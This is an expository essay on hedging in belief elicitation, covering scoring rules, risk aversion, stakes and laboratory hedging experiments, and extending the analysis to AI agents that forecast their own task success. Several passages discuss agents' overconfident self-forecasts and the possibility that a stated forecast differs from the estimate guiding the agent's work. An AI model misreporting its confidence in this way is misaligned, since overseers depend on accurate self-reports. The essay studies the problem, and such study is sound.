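# Hedging in belief elicitation and the evaluation of AI agents that both predict and act

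## How a stated belief can serve as insurance

Belief elicitation means asking a subject to report a probability, or a guess, about an uncertain event. Experimental economists use it on people in the laboratory. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, says the usual targets include an opponent's move in a game, the subject's own quiz score and somebody else's score. Evaluators now ask AI models similar questions.

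Experimenters commonly pay subjects both for the accuracy of a stated belief and for a decision whose outcome depends on the same event. A subject who dislikes risk can treat these as two bets and place them on opposite sides, so that a win on one makes up for a loss on the other. Economists call this hedging. The stated belief then works as insurance and may differ from what the subject believes. Sometimes hedging changes the decision as well.

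### Why experimenters ask for beliefs

A person's choice depends on both what she wants and what she expects, and an observer often can't separate the two from the choice alone. *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* (Schotter and Trevino, 2013) gives an example from the economist Charles Manski. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Two proposers can make the same generous offer, one because she likes fairness and the other because she expects a low offer to be rejected. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask what they expect.

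Bad choices are ambiguous in the same way. Someone who cooperates with a partner and gets exploited may have mistakenly expected cooperation in return, or may have expected exploitation and cooperated anyway. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, say a main reason to measure beliefs is to distinguish a failure to form accurate beliefs from a failure to act on them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, apply the same reasoning to AI. A medical agent that asks a patient no follow-up questions may be overconfident about its diagnosis, or it may treat each question as a burden on the patient, and a developer would fix those two faults differently.

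People often fail to act on their stated beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker (2008), in *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games*, had subjects play 14 two-person games with three options each and say what they expected their opponents to do. In almost half of the games, on average, subjects did not choose the best action given their own stated belief. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, collected data from seven studies on how often subjects did choose that action, and found headline rates from 52% to 89%. The highest rate comes from games with two options, where choosing at random would already score 50%.

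All of these rates depend on the assumption that subjects reported their true beliefs. If some subjects used their reports as insurance, some of their apparent failures to act on their beliefs would really be failures to report those beliefs accurately.

### Paying for a truthful probability

An experimenter can encourage honest reports by paying more for closer ones, but the payment formula matters. Suppose a subject believes that an event has a 70% chance, and the experimenter pays her 1 minus the absolute difference between her report q and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). Her expected payment is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest at q = 1, so she does best by claiming certainty.

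Squaring the distance removes the problem. Glenn Brier devised the quadratic scoring rule in 1950 to give weather forecasters a reason to state their honest opinion about rain, and it remains the most common rule in the laboratory. In its simplest form the subject receives

S₁(q) = 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens, and

S₀(q) = 1 − q² if it does not.

Let p be the probability she actually holds. Her expected score is

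p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p + 2pq − q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The report q appears only in the last term, a deduction that is zero exactly when q = p. If p = 0.7, the truthful report earns 0.79 on average, compared with 0.75 for a report of 0.5 and 0.70 for a report of 1. A payment scheme in which the truthful report has the highest expected value is called a proper scoring rule, and the quadratic rule is one of many.

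The proof assumes that the subject cares only about her average payment and that nothing else she owns or hopes for depends on the event. She has a reason to hedge only if both assumptions fail.

### Risk aversion and the coordination game

A risk-averse person prefers a surer payment to a riskier one with the same expected value, and often to one with a somewhat higher expected value. Economists usually describe this with a utility function, which converts money into the value a person places on it. One standard choice is u(x) = x^(1−r), where r measures risk aversion and is below 1 in the cases considered here. At r = 0, utility equals the amount of money, and the person is risk-neutral. At r = 0.5, utility is the square root of the amount, and the person values a coin toss for £10 or nothing the same as £2.50 for certain. According to Blanco and colleagues, experimenters commonly observe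 values of r from 0.3 to 0.5.

They illustrate hedging with a simple game in which two players each choose A or B without communicating. A player earns x if the two choices match and nothing otherwise. Each player also guesses the other's choice and earns another x if the guess is correct. The total for each combination is as follows.

| Own choice and guess | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
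|---|---|---|
| Choose A, guess A | 2x | 0 |
| Choose A, guess B | x | x |
| Choose B, guess A | x | x |
| Choose B, guess B | 0 | 2x |

Suppose the player thinks the other will choose A with probability p, and p is above one half. The straightforward course is to choose A and guess A, which pays 2x with probability p and nothing otherwise. But if she chooses A and guesses B, exactly one of her two bets must win, and she receives x whatever happens. She prefers the certain x when its utility exceeds the expected utility of the gamble:

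x^(1−r) > p(2x)^(1−r).

Dividing both sides by x^(1−r) leaves 1 > p · 2^(1−r), or p < 2^(r−1). With r = 0.5 the threshold is 1/√2, about 0.71, so a player that risk-averse who thinks A has a two-in-three chance will hedge. With r = 0.3 the threshold falls to about 0.62. With r = 0 it is one half, so a risk-neutral player who thinks A is the more likely choice never hedges.

If x is £10 and p is 0.65, the straightforward course is worth £13 on average and the hedge is worth £10. The player with r = 0.5 gives up £3 on average to insure against a 35% chance of leaving with nothing.

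The prize x drops out of the condition, so doubling both payments would not change anyone's choice. This result depends on using this particular utility function and applying it only to the money in the experiment. Blanco and colleagues use the function to illustrate the logic, and they caution that its predictions depend on a person's existing wealth, which experimenters can almost never observe. They later based a laboratory experiment on a version of this game, and a sizable share of the players hedged.

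In the table, a player can secure x in two ways, and each distorts a different part of the data. If she chooses A and guesses B, her choice reflects her belief but her guess misreports it. If she chooses B and guesses A, the reverse is true. An experimenter sees a mismatch in both cases and cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether the choice or the guess reflects her belief.

In less stylised games, one person can distort both her stated belief and her action. Blanco and colleagues describe a subject who must decide whether to trust a partner with money. She trusts, then states a more pessimistic belief about the partner than she really holds, so that she at least earns the reward for a good forecast if the partner betrays her. Because that reward would offset some of her loss, she may also trust when she isn't optimistic enough to do so without it.

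A mismatch can also occur without hedging. In Wolff and Folli's main experiment, participants picked one of four boxes and earned €7 if their pick differed from that of a randomly drawn earlier participant. Wolff and Folli paid for the pick in one round and for the stated belief in another, so the two payments never depended on the same earlier participant's choice. Only about 68% of picks were best responses to the stated beliefs, compared with the 25% that random picking would produce. Their explanation is that many beliefs are unsteady. When they asked participants for the same belief again after a seven-second pause, with no new information, the answers often changed.

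### Hedging, shading and reactivity

Risk aversion can distort a report even when the subject has no other bet. Under the quadratic rule a report near 0 or 1 can earn a very high score or a very low one, while a report near one half earns a middling score either way. A cautious person therefore moves her report towards the middle, which is usually called shading. Schotter and Trevino give the general formula. For a subject who treats probabilities at face value it amounts to

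q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(S₁)/u′(S₀)],

where u′ is the extra utility from a little more money. For a likely event and a report above one half, S₁ is the larger score, and extra money is worth less to someone who already has more. The last ratio is then below 1 and pulls the reported odds towards even. With square-root utility, a subject who believes 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.65, and one who believes 0.9 by reporting about 0.83.

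Shading moves a report towards one half, whichever way the subject has bet, and never past it. The direction of hedging depends on the other bet, and hedging can reverse a report completely, as it does when the player who expects A guesses B. At p = 0.5, a risk-averse player has no reason to shade but still has good reason to hedge. Shading does not occur in the coordination game, because if only the guess paid, anyone who prefers a better chance of the prize would do best to name the likelier option, however cautious they were.

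Remedies for shading may not work on hedging. Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed paying subjects in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. Only two payments are then possible, so the shape of the subject's utility function between them no longer matters, and she maximises her chance of the larger one. But as Schotter and Trevino note, Hossain and Okui warned that the method has problems when the subject has a personal stake in the event. Risk aversion also does not explain all reports near the middle. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that false reports were systematically biased towards the centre, and that telling subjects more about the incentives made their reports less truthful.

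Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by being asked for a belief, whether or not the answer is rewarded. Asking a player for a probability makes her think about her opponent, which can change a decision she would otherwise have made on impulse, even if the belief she states is honest. Studies disagree about how often this happens.

An experimenter can separate these effects by changing what she pays for. If she stops paying for the decision, and the subject has no other interest in the event, the subject has no motive to hedge, but shading remains. Not paying for the belief removes the motive for both hedging and shading, though reactivity can remain and the subject has less reason to report carefully.

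### An agent that forecasts its own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a software engineer who needs to fix an error in a login service. Before giving the job to a coding agent, she asks how likely it is to succeed and is told 72%. The estimate rises to 78% while the agent is working and to 92% when the finished patch is reviewed, but the patch fails.

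In their experiments, a separate agent running on the same underlying model made the forecasts, which were usually far above the true success rate. In *Blind Spots* (2026), each model estimated its chance of solving a task before taking any action, and predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Like the experimental economist, the engineer cannot tell whether a stated belief is sincere. The 72% may be a sincere misjudgement, or it may differ from whatever estimate guided the work. Hedging against failure would normally lower a forecast, since a low forecast scores well when the work goes badly, but the measured forecasts were too high. Hedging is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of these gaps, though it remains possible because nobody observes the forecast the model would have given with nothing at stake.

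Some training schemes already reward both the action and the stated belief, a design that an economist would recognise as hedging-prone. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to state with every action its confidence c that the whole task would succeed. In the live version, the training signal adds credit for the task's outcome Y (1 for success, 0 for failure) to a score built mainly on the quadratic rule, 1 − (c − Y)². A further complication, absent from the coordination game, is that the agent's own actions help to bring about the event it forecasts.

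Economists guard against hedging in two main ways. They either pay for only one task, drawn at random after all the choices are made, or have one subject predict and another act. They developed both methods for people who earn money and dislike risk. Which parts of these methods does an evaluator still need when the subject is an AI model that both predicts and acts, and which distortions would the methods fail to remove?

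## What theory predicts when the predictor has a stake

### The no-stake condition

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler 1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) compares three ways of eliciting a person's probability for an event and examines what happens when something else the person owns or hopes for depends on that event. Kadane and Winkler call the absence of any such interest the no-stakes condition.

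One method was a scoring rule. In another, the subject priced promissory notes that pay a fixed sum if the event occurs. In the lottery procedure, she compares winning a prize if the event occurs with winning the same prize at a known chance, and the experimenter looks for the chance at which she likes both equally.

A risk-neutral subject reveals her belief under all three procedures. A risk-averse subject with no stake reveals it under the lottery procedure, but under the other two her answer approaches her belief only as the payments shrink towards zero. If a risk-averse subject does have a stake, all three procedures can give the wrong probability.

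The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that an experimenter could ignore risk aversion as long as the payments were small. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that the subject's wealth apart from these payments must also be independent of the event she is asked about.

### A bonus that depends on the event

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, worked out which way a stake pushes the report. Their subject holds a belief p that an event will occur, cannot influence the event, and maximises expected utility. They use the term response function for R(p), the report that is best for her given her belief. With no stake, it is the q that maximises

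p·u(S₁(q)) + (1 − p)·u(S₀(q)).

Under the quadratic rule, raising the report slightly increases S₁, her pay if the event occurs, at the rate 2(1 − q). It reduces S₀, her pay if the event does not occur, at the rate 2q. At the best report the expected gain in utility equals the expected loss:

p(1 − q)·u′(S₁) = (1 − p)q·u′(S₀).

This is a rearrangement of the earlier formula for shading. Other proper scoring rules multiply both rates by a common factor that cancels, so the condition has the same form for all of them.

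Take a subject with logarithmic utility, for whom the value of a little more money is u′(x) = 1/x, and suppose she believes the event has a 70% chance. The condition becomes

0.7(1 − q)/(2q − q²) = 0.3q/(1 − q²),

and the solution is q ≈ 0.62. She shades her report by about eight percentage points.

Now suppose she also receives a bonus Δ if the event occurs. Her income in that case is Δ + S₁, and the condition changes to

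p(1 − q)·u′(Δ + S₁) = (1 − p)q·u′(S₀).

With Δ = 1, the solution is exactly 0.50. At that report, S₁ and S₀ are both 0.75, so the left side is 0.35/1.75 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.15/0.75 = 0.2.

The bonus makes her richer if the event occurs, so extra money is worth less to her in that case. She therefore lowers her report, which moves some of her accuracy pay to the case where the event does not occur. An honest report of 0.70 would leave her with 1.91 if the event occurs and 0.51 if it does not, while a report of 0.50 leaves her with 1.75 and 0.75. She gives up 0.04 on average to raise her income by almost half if the event does not occur.

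A penalty has the opposite effect from a bonus and raises the report. Neither changes a risk-neutral subject's report, because her u′ is constant and Δ drops out of the condition.

A stake can bring the report closer to the subject's true belief. She reports truthfully when honesty would give her the same income whether or not the event happens. Under the quadratic rule, this occurs at a belief of (1 − Δ)/2, which is 0.25 for a bonus of 0.5. Below that belief she still overstates, but often by less than she would with no stake. For example, if she believes 0.10, she would report 0.22 with no stake and 0.13 with a bonus of 0.5.

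For any fixed stake, a higher belief leads to a higher report. An experimenter who knew the subject's utility function, wealth and stake could therefore infer a belief of 0.70 from a report of 0.50. Outside the laboratory, experimenters rarely know these things. Armantier and Treich also point out that the payment for a forecast is likely to be tiny compared with a forecaster's stake in the stock market, a natural disaster or the future of her industry.

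### Why smaller payments may not reduce the bias

Experimenters often try to limit the effect of risk aversion by paying little for accuracy. Armantier and Treich show that this can make reports less truthful even when the subject has no stake. The effect depends on how relative risk aversion, −x·u″(x)/u′(x), changes with income. Relative risk aversion measures how strongly a person dislikes a gamble over a given fraction of her income. Smaller payments reduce shading if it rises with income and increase shading if it falls.

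Logarithmic utility applied only to the money in the experiment lies between these cases, because its relative risk aversion is always 1. Multiplying every payment by a constant a adds ln a to the subject's utility and leaves her best report at 0.62. But if she must pay a fixed fee of 0.2 out of her earnings, lower pay makes her more cautious, because the fee takes up a larger share of a smaller payment. She reports 0.61 at full pay and 0.58 at half pay.

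Cutting the accuracy pay can distort the report more when the predictor has a stake. The table gives her best report for a belief of 0.70 under logarithmic utility. "Other money" is wealth she has whether or not the event occurs.

| Other money | Accuracy pay | Report with no stake | Report with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| None | Half | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| None | Almost zero | 0.62 | Almost 0 |
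| 1 | Full | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 1 | Half | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 1 | Almost zero | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A subject with other money and no stake behaves as de Finetti expected, and her report approaches 0.70 as the payments shrink. With the bonus, her report moves away from 0.70. If w is her other money, then as the accuracy pay approaches zero her reported odds approach

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(w + Δ)/u′(w)].

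Small payments remove the risk that comes from the scoring rule, but her wealth still depends on whether the event occurs. Here, extra money is worth half as much to her if it does, so odds of 7 to 3 become odds of 7 to 6, a probability of 0.54. A subject with no other money has an even stronger reason to lower her report. If the event does not occur, the accuracy payment is all she has, and the smaller it is, the more any extra money is worth to her.

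### When the subject can also bet

Somebody else set the stake in these examples, but in a hedging-prone design the subject partly chooses it through her action. Armantier and Treich model this by giving her a sum of money and letting her bet any part of it on the event at net odds k. A bet of α gains kα if the event occurs and loses α otherwise.

She now makes two choices, and each has its own condition. Write W₁ for her total income if the event occurs and W₀ for her total income if it does not. When she bets some of the money but not all of it, the best bet satisfies

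pk·u′(W₁) = (1 − p)·u′(W₀),

and the best report satisfies

p(1 − q)·u′(W₁) = (1 − p)q·u′(W₀).

Dividing the first equation by the second gives k/(1 − q) = 1/q, and therefore

q = 1/(1 + k).

Her report equals the bet's break-even probability, the chance at which the bet would neither gain nor lose money on average. It does not depend on her belief or her utility function. At even odds (k = 1), she reports 0.50.

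This happens because she has two ways to move money between the case where the event occurs and the case where it does not. For each unit she gives up if the event does not occur, the bet gives her k units if it does, and raising her report gives her (1 − q)/q units. If these exchange rates differed, she could gain by using more of the cheaper method and less of the other, so she adjusts her report until they match and expresses her belief through the size of the bet.

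Suppose the subject with logarithmic utility receives 0.5 and can bet any part of it, α, on the event at even odds. If she reports 0.50, her score is 0.75 either way, so her income is 1.25 + α if the event occurs and 1.25 − α if it does not. Her best bet is then α = 1.25(2p − 1), where p is her belief that the event will occur. This bet is zero at p = 0.50 and reaches the limit of 0.5 at p = 0.70, so she reports 0.50 for every belief in between.

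| Belief | Best bet | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Once she has bet everything, she can no longer adjust the bet, and it acts as a fixed stake. Before counting her score, she has 1 more if the event occurs than if it does not, so at a belief of 0.70 she makes the same report as she did with a bonus of 1. Above 0.70 her report rises again, but it stays well below her belief.

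If the stake were fixed, an experimenter who knew everything about it could correct the report. Here the experimenter can't recover the belief from the report alone, because beliefs of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 all produce the same report. An experimenter who also knew the predictor's utility function and wealth could infer a belief in this range from the bet, but the belief was supposed to help explain the bet.

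The scoring rule can also distort the bet. At net odds of 3 to 1, the bet breaks even at a probability of 0.25. With the same 0.5 to bet, this subject starts betting at a belief of only about 0.18, even though she expects the bet to lose money. When she thinks an event is unlikely and reports a low probability, she earns most of her accuracy pay if the event does not occur. A small bet on the event insures her against the lower accuracy pay she would get if it did. An observer who saw only the bet would conclude that she was more optimistic than she is, or that she liked risk.

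Armantier and Treich also tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment, and their subjects followed them only in part.

### Paying in lottery tickets

Hossain and Okui's proposal to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize is known as the binarized scoring rule. Under the quadratic version, a subject who reports q wins the prize with probability S₁(q) if the event occurs and with probability S₀(q) if it does not. If winning adds U to her utility, then reporting q adds

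[p·S₁(q) + (1 − p)·S₀(q)] × U

on average. The bracket is the expected quadratic score, and U multiplies it equally for every report, so she reports 0.70 however much she dislikes risk.

This argument assumes that the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the event occurs. As Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, points out, the binarized rule avoids assumptions about attitudes to risk but still needs this one. Let the prize add U₁ to her utility if the event occurs and U₀ if it does not. Her best report is then

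q = pU₁/[pU₁ + (1 − p)U₀],

which equals p only when U₁ = U₀.

A stake in money makes U₁ and U₀ differ. For example, the subject with logarithmic utility might have 1 in other money, a cash bonus of 1 if the event occurs, and tickets for a prize of 1. If the event occurs, winning the prize raises her wealth from 2 to 3, which adds ln 1.5, or about 0.41, to her utility. If it does not occur, winning raises her wealth from 1 to 2, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69. With a belief of 0.70 she reports 0.58, about what she would report if the experimenter paid for accuracy in cash. Without the bonus, she would report 0.66 if paid in cash and the truthful 0.70 if paid in tickets.

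The remedy is to pay the stake in tickets too. Suppose half of the tickets depend on her score and the other half are hers if the event occurs. Her chance of winning is ½S₁(q) + ½ if it occurs and ½S₀(q) if it does not, or on average

½[p·S₁(q) + (1 − p)·S₀(q)] + ½p.

The bonus contributes only the last term, which does not contain q, so the truthful report is again best. More generally, Armantier and Treich state that under expected utility, tickets produce honest reports as long as all payments, including the stake and any winnings from bets, are in tickets. The tickets must also be for the same prize in the same draw. If the bonus had a separate draw, she could win two prizes, and she would again have a reason to hedge if the second were worth less to her than the first.

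Armantier and Treich mention doubts about whether people paid in tickets behave as if they were risk-neutral. The method also changes the action. In an experiment on investing or buying insurance, paying people in tickets removes, at least in theory, the risk aversion that the experimenter wanted to observe. And an experimenter can't convert outside stakes, such as a forecaster's pension or job, into tickets.

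### Scoring rules designed for risk-averse subjects

Another approach is to keep paying in money but redesign the payments. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, do this for subjects with the utility function −e^(−θz), where z is money and θ measures risk aversion. An experimenter who knows θ can choose payments whose utilities form a proper scoring rule, so that the subject maximises expected utility by telling the truth. Liu and Saona describe every rule that has this property for a given θ.

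They prove that when θ is unknown, a rule that makes honesty optimal for every degree of risk aversion can elicit little more than which outcome the subject thinks is likelier. It pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome the subject rated likelier occurs, and a fixed lower amount otherwise. A report of 0.60 earns the same as one of 0.90, so the rule gives the subject no reason to choose between them. Payments can vary somewhat more for reports of complete certainty, and a rule that ignores the report also satisfies the condition.

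Liu and Saona also ask how to make a subject willing to do costly research before she reports. With payments limited to a fixed range and two possible outcomes, they find a best rule that groups reports only by whether they are above or below the probability she started with. The strongest incentive to do research can therefore come from a rule that barely distinguishes between probabilities. In one of their examples, research would move a belief from 0.50 to either 0.75 or 0.25. A risk-neutral subject would pay up to 0.25 for this research and a moderately risk-averse one up to 0.263, but the amount approaches zero as risk aversion grows without limit.

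Their subject has no stake beyond the payment and the cost of research. The new rules would not fully correct for an added stake. If she receives a bonus Δ when the event occurs, her utility in that case is multiplied by e^(−θΔ), and she chooses her report as if her odds had been multiplied by the same factor. With θ = ln 2 and Δ = 1, the factor is one half, so a subject who believes the chance is 0.70 does best by reporting 0.54, even under a rule designed for her exact degree of risk aversion. Asking only which outcome is more likely does not solve the problem either, because she would name the event only if she thought its chance was above two thirds.

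### Stakes that the experimenter cannot observe

Correcting any of these reports requires knowing the stake. *The Impossibility of Experimental Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Safra, 1995) studies the case where the experimenter does not know it. As Armantier and Treich summarise the result, an experimenter who cannot observe the stakes cannot elicit unbiased beliefs from marginal rates of substitution, which are the rates at which a person would trade a little money if the event does not occur for a little money if it does. The result holds even if the experimenter knows the subject's utility function and can run several experiments.

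Logarithmic utility shows the difficulty. A subject with wealth w₁ if the event occurs and w₀ if it does not trades at the rate

[p/(1 − p)] × [w₀/w₁].

Someone who assigns an event a probability of 0.70 and will be twice as rich if it occurs trades at a rate of 7/6, the same rate as someone who assigns it 0.54 and has no stake. Both accept and refuse the same small bets, so the experimenter cannot tell them apart by offering more small bets.

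The result applies to inference from these rates and does not rule out every other method. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) proposes two. One assumes that utility has an upper and a lower limit, and the other infers the subject's unobserved wealth from her choices before eliciting her belief. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) develops a design for people who value money differently depending on what happens. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) explains why these methods are hard to use. Those that rely on limits to utility approach the true belief only as the payments grow without bound, so the experimenter must either spend very large sums or make the payments hypothetical.

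A stake also need not involve money. In Tsakas's main example, a man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness, and his wife thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She values extra money more if he recovers, because they could then spend it together. If she values it twice as much and is paid in lottery tickets, her best report is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. Her stake raises the reported probability of the outcome she hopes for, whereas a cash bonus lowers it. To predict which way a stake will shift a report, an experimenter has to know whether the good outcome makes further reward more or less valuable to the subject.

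The 2021 paper by Tsakas contains a test that detects the direction of the distortion in a stated belief without measuring the subject's stake. The experimenter first uses the binarized rule to elicit a belief, such as the probability that a candidate will win an election. The experimenter then offers the subject a choice between two coin tosses, using a prize for the subject and a donation to the candidate's campaign. In one toss, the subject gets either both the prize and the donation or neither. In the other, she gets exactly one of them. Because the donation makes victory more likely, a subject who values the prize more if the candidate wins prefers the both-or-neither toss. Valuing the prize more in that case would also have led her to overstate her belief. Choosing both-or-neither therefore reveals an overstated belief, choosing exactly one reveals an understated belief, and indifference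 reveals an honest one.

In the 2022 paper, Tsakas recovers the belief itself by asking about something else. Suppose the husband is unknowingly in a drug trial, with an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo. The experimenter asks the wife how likely he is to have received the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he does not. She is paid for each answer only if the outcome in the question occurs, so the different value of money in the other outcome cannot affect her answer. Once his health is settled, she also has no reason to care which treatment he had.

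Suppose she answers 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he does not. These answers must average to the known 50%, so if R is the overall chance of recovery that she has in mind,

0.25R + 0.5625(1 − R) = 0.5,

which gives R = 0.2. Her chance of recovery on the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2/0.5, or 10%. Since the placebo does nothing, this is the belief the experimenter wanted.

Drug trials are rarely available, but Tsakas shows that evidence of uncertain quality can serve the same purpose. The experimenter could tell the wife that a doctor predicts recovery, and that there is an even chance that this doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. The experimenter would then ask her how likely it is that the doctor is a charlatan, given each outcome. The calculation assumes that the wife updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, although Tsakas describes how to adjust it with extra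 data if she doesn't. It also assumes that she has no stake in the substitute question once the outcome is known. In the drug trial, this assumption would fail if the drug had lasting side effects.

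## Laboratory tests of whether people hedge

Theory predicts that many risk-averse people will hedge if an experimenter pays them for both an action and a stated belief. In practice, they also have to notice the opportunity and think it worth taking. Blanco and colleagues ran what they describe as the first direct test of whether people hedge, with 282 students in London and Copenhagen between 2007 and 2009.

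Blanco and colleagues had groups play the same game under two payment schemes. Some groups earned money from both the action and the guess. For the others, a random draw at the end decided which of the two would pay, so a good result on one could not offset a bad result on the other. Each point was worth twice as much under random payment, which kept the average reward for each task about the same. Since subjects can hedge only when both tasks pay, a difference between the groups would suggest hedging. The researchers did not have to measure anyone's risk aversion, and shading could not explain a difference because it affects both groups alike.

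### A prisoner's dilemma with little to insure

The London experiment used a sequential prisoner's dilemma. If the first mover defects, both players get 10 points. If she cooperates, the second mover can either cooperate, which gives both players 14, or defect, which gives the first mover 7 and the second mover 17. A selfish, risk-neutral first mover cooperates if she thinks the second mover has at least a 3/7 chance (about 43%) of cooperating.

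Sixty students took part in sessions of ten. Each student first decided what she would do as second mover if the first mover cooperated. She then guessed how many of the nine others had chosen to cooperate in that role, and could earn up to 15 points for accuracy under a quadratic rule. Finally, she chose what to do as first mover. She got no feedback between tasks and did not yet know which role she would have.

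A first mover could insure herself by cooperating and stating a low guess. If first movers hedged this way, paying them for both tasks would lead more of them to cooperate, lead those who cooperated to state lower guesses, or both.

Blanco and colleagues found neither. When both tasks paid, 16 of 30 first movers cooperated, compared with 17 of 30 under random payment. Cooperators' mean guesses in the two conditions were 6.13 and 6.18 out of nine, and defectors' were 2.64 and 2.69. When both tasks paid, no cooperator stated a guess that would have made defection the better choice for a risk-neutral player. In a questionnaire afterwards, no one mentioned hedging, although 8 of the 30 subjects said they had made their guess less extreme than their real belief to reduce risk. Under random payment, 9 of 30 said the same. These subjects disliked risk and knew how to reduce it within the guessing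 task, but apparently did not think of using one task to offset the risk in the other.

With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A 95% confidence interval for the change in cooperation runs from a drop of about 29 percentage points to a rise of about 22, and the interval for the change in the cooperators' guesses is about one person out of nine in either direction.

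The incentive to hedge was also weak, because the guess concerned nine people while the first mover's payoff depended on only one of them, and because small errors reduced the payment only slightly under the quadratic rule. Suppose a first mover expects six of the nine to cooperate but guesses five as insurance. If only three cooperate, she earns about 0.9 points more than if she had guessed six. By comparison, she receives 7 points less if her own partner defects than if he cooperates.

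A player with square-root utility would cooperate if she thought the other player's chance of cooperating was at least about 47%. Paying for both tasks lowers that threshold to about 45%. Few subjects probably held beliefs between the two thresholds, since the average guess was equivalent to about 68% among those who cooperated and 29% among those who defected.

Blanco and colleagues still advise against declaring an experiment safe just because a standard utility function implies little reason to hedge. The function did not fit their data well. Subjects would have to be fairly risk averse, and hold beliefs within a tiny range, for it to explain the shading they described. To make the hedge easier to see, Blanco and colleagues also ran a version that presented the first mover's choice as a financial investment with the same payoffs, and they found no hedging there either.

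### A game designed to make hedging obvious

In the Copenhagen experiment, Blanco and colleagues made the opportunity to hedge as obvious as they could. Two players each chose X or Y and earned nothing if their choices matched. If the choices differed, the player who chose X earned 16 points and the player who chose Y earned 14.

Each player also guessed the other's choice on a ten-step scale from "strongly X" to "strongly Y". The strongest guess earned 15 points if right and none if wrong, while the weakest earned 7 if right and 4 if wrong. This is not a proper scoring rule, since it rewards claims of certainty. Blanco and colleagues accepted this because extreme guesses make hedging easier to detect.

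When both tasks paid, the combinations with the strongest guesses were worth the following totals.

| Own choice and guess | Other player chooses X | Other player chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Choose X, guess strongly X | 15 | 16 |
| Choose Y, guess strongly Y | 14 | 15 |
| Choose X, guess strongly Y | 0 | 31 |
| Choose Y, guess strongly X | 29 | 0 |

The top two rows are hedges. Choosing X and guessing strongly X guarantees at least 15 points. A player who thinks X and Y are equally likely would average 15.5 points from either this hedge or choosing X and guessing strongly Y, so she can hedge without lowering her average. Blanco and colleagues calculated that people with ordinary risk aversion would hedge if they put the chance of X between about 45% and 60%. The game gave players no clear clue about what the other would do, so they had little reason to hold a belief far from 50%.

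The table combines two random-payment groups, one of which also read a paragraph explaining that earnings on one task could not make up for losses on the other.

| | Both tasks paid | One task paid at random |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 40 | 74 |
| Guess contradicted own choice, at any strength | 16 (40%) | 26 (35%) |
| Chose a hedge from the top two rows | 13 (33%) | 12 (16%) |
| Described the hedge in the questionnaire | 15 (38%) | 2 (3%) |
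| Chose the hedge and described it | 11 (28%) | 0 |

The hedging combinations were twice as common when both tasks paid. This difference is borderline significant, with p = 0.058 on Fisher's exact test and p = 0.048 on the more powerful Boschloo's test. It is not significant against either random-payment group alone.

When both tasks paid, the total number of guesses that contradicted the subject's own choice hardly changed, but more of those guesses were the strongest possible. Blanco and colleagues had predicted the shift to the strongest guess, because a weaker one gives up average earnings and insures less well. A player who chooses at random, or has only a vague hunch, has no particular reason to make the strongest guess.

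### Responding to hedging by others

Some subjects understood the hedge and decided against it. One "saw the guess task as a kind of insurance" but preferred an even chance of a higher payoff. Others thought the hedge was so obvious that most people would use it. They expected their partner to choose X and guess strongly X, so they chose Y and guessed strongly X. If they were right about their partner, this paid 29 points, almost twice as much as hedging. One of them expected many participants to take the secure payoff and explained, "I therefore gambled to win 29 ECU" (the experimental currency).

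These players were not hedging, and their stated beliefs may have been sincere. But those beliefs were about a different game from the one the experimenters wanted to study. If the experiment had paid players only for their actions, their partners would have had no reason to choose X as part of a hedge, and these players might have held different beliefs and acted differently.

An experimenter could easily miss this effect, because a hedger who chooses X and an opponent who responds by choosing Y cancel each other out in the totals. The overall share of X can stay the same even though the payment scheme has changed both decisions. In the extreme case, every player might expect everyone else to hedge. All of them would then choose Y and report a strong belief that their opponent will choose X, and the experimenter would see no hedging even though the opportunity to hedge had determined everyone's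 behaviour. The shift would have been easier to see in a game that rewarded matching choices, because hedgers and those responding to them would have moved towards the same action.

The experiment shows that some people reason this way, but gives little idea of how many. Of the 15 subjects who described the hedge when both tasks paid, 11 used it, so at most four people in that treatment could have responded to hedging by others. Some of those four said they did not mind the risk. A few more subjects gave the same explanation in another treatment, where the guess was simpler.

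### Simpler guesses and an easier way to be safe

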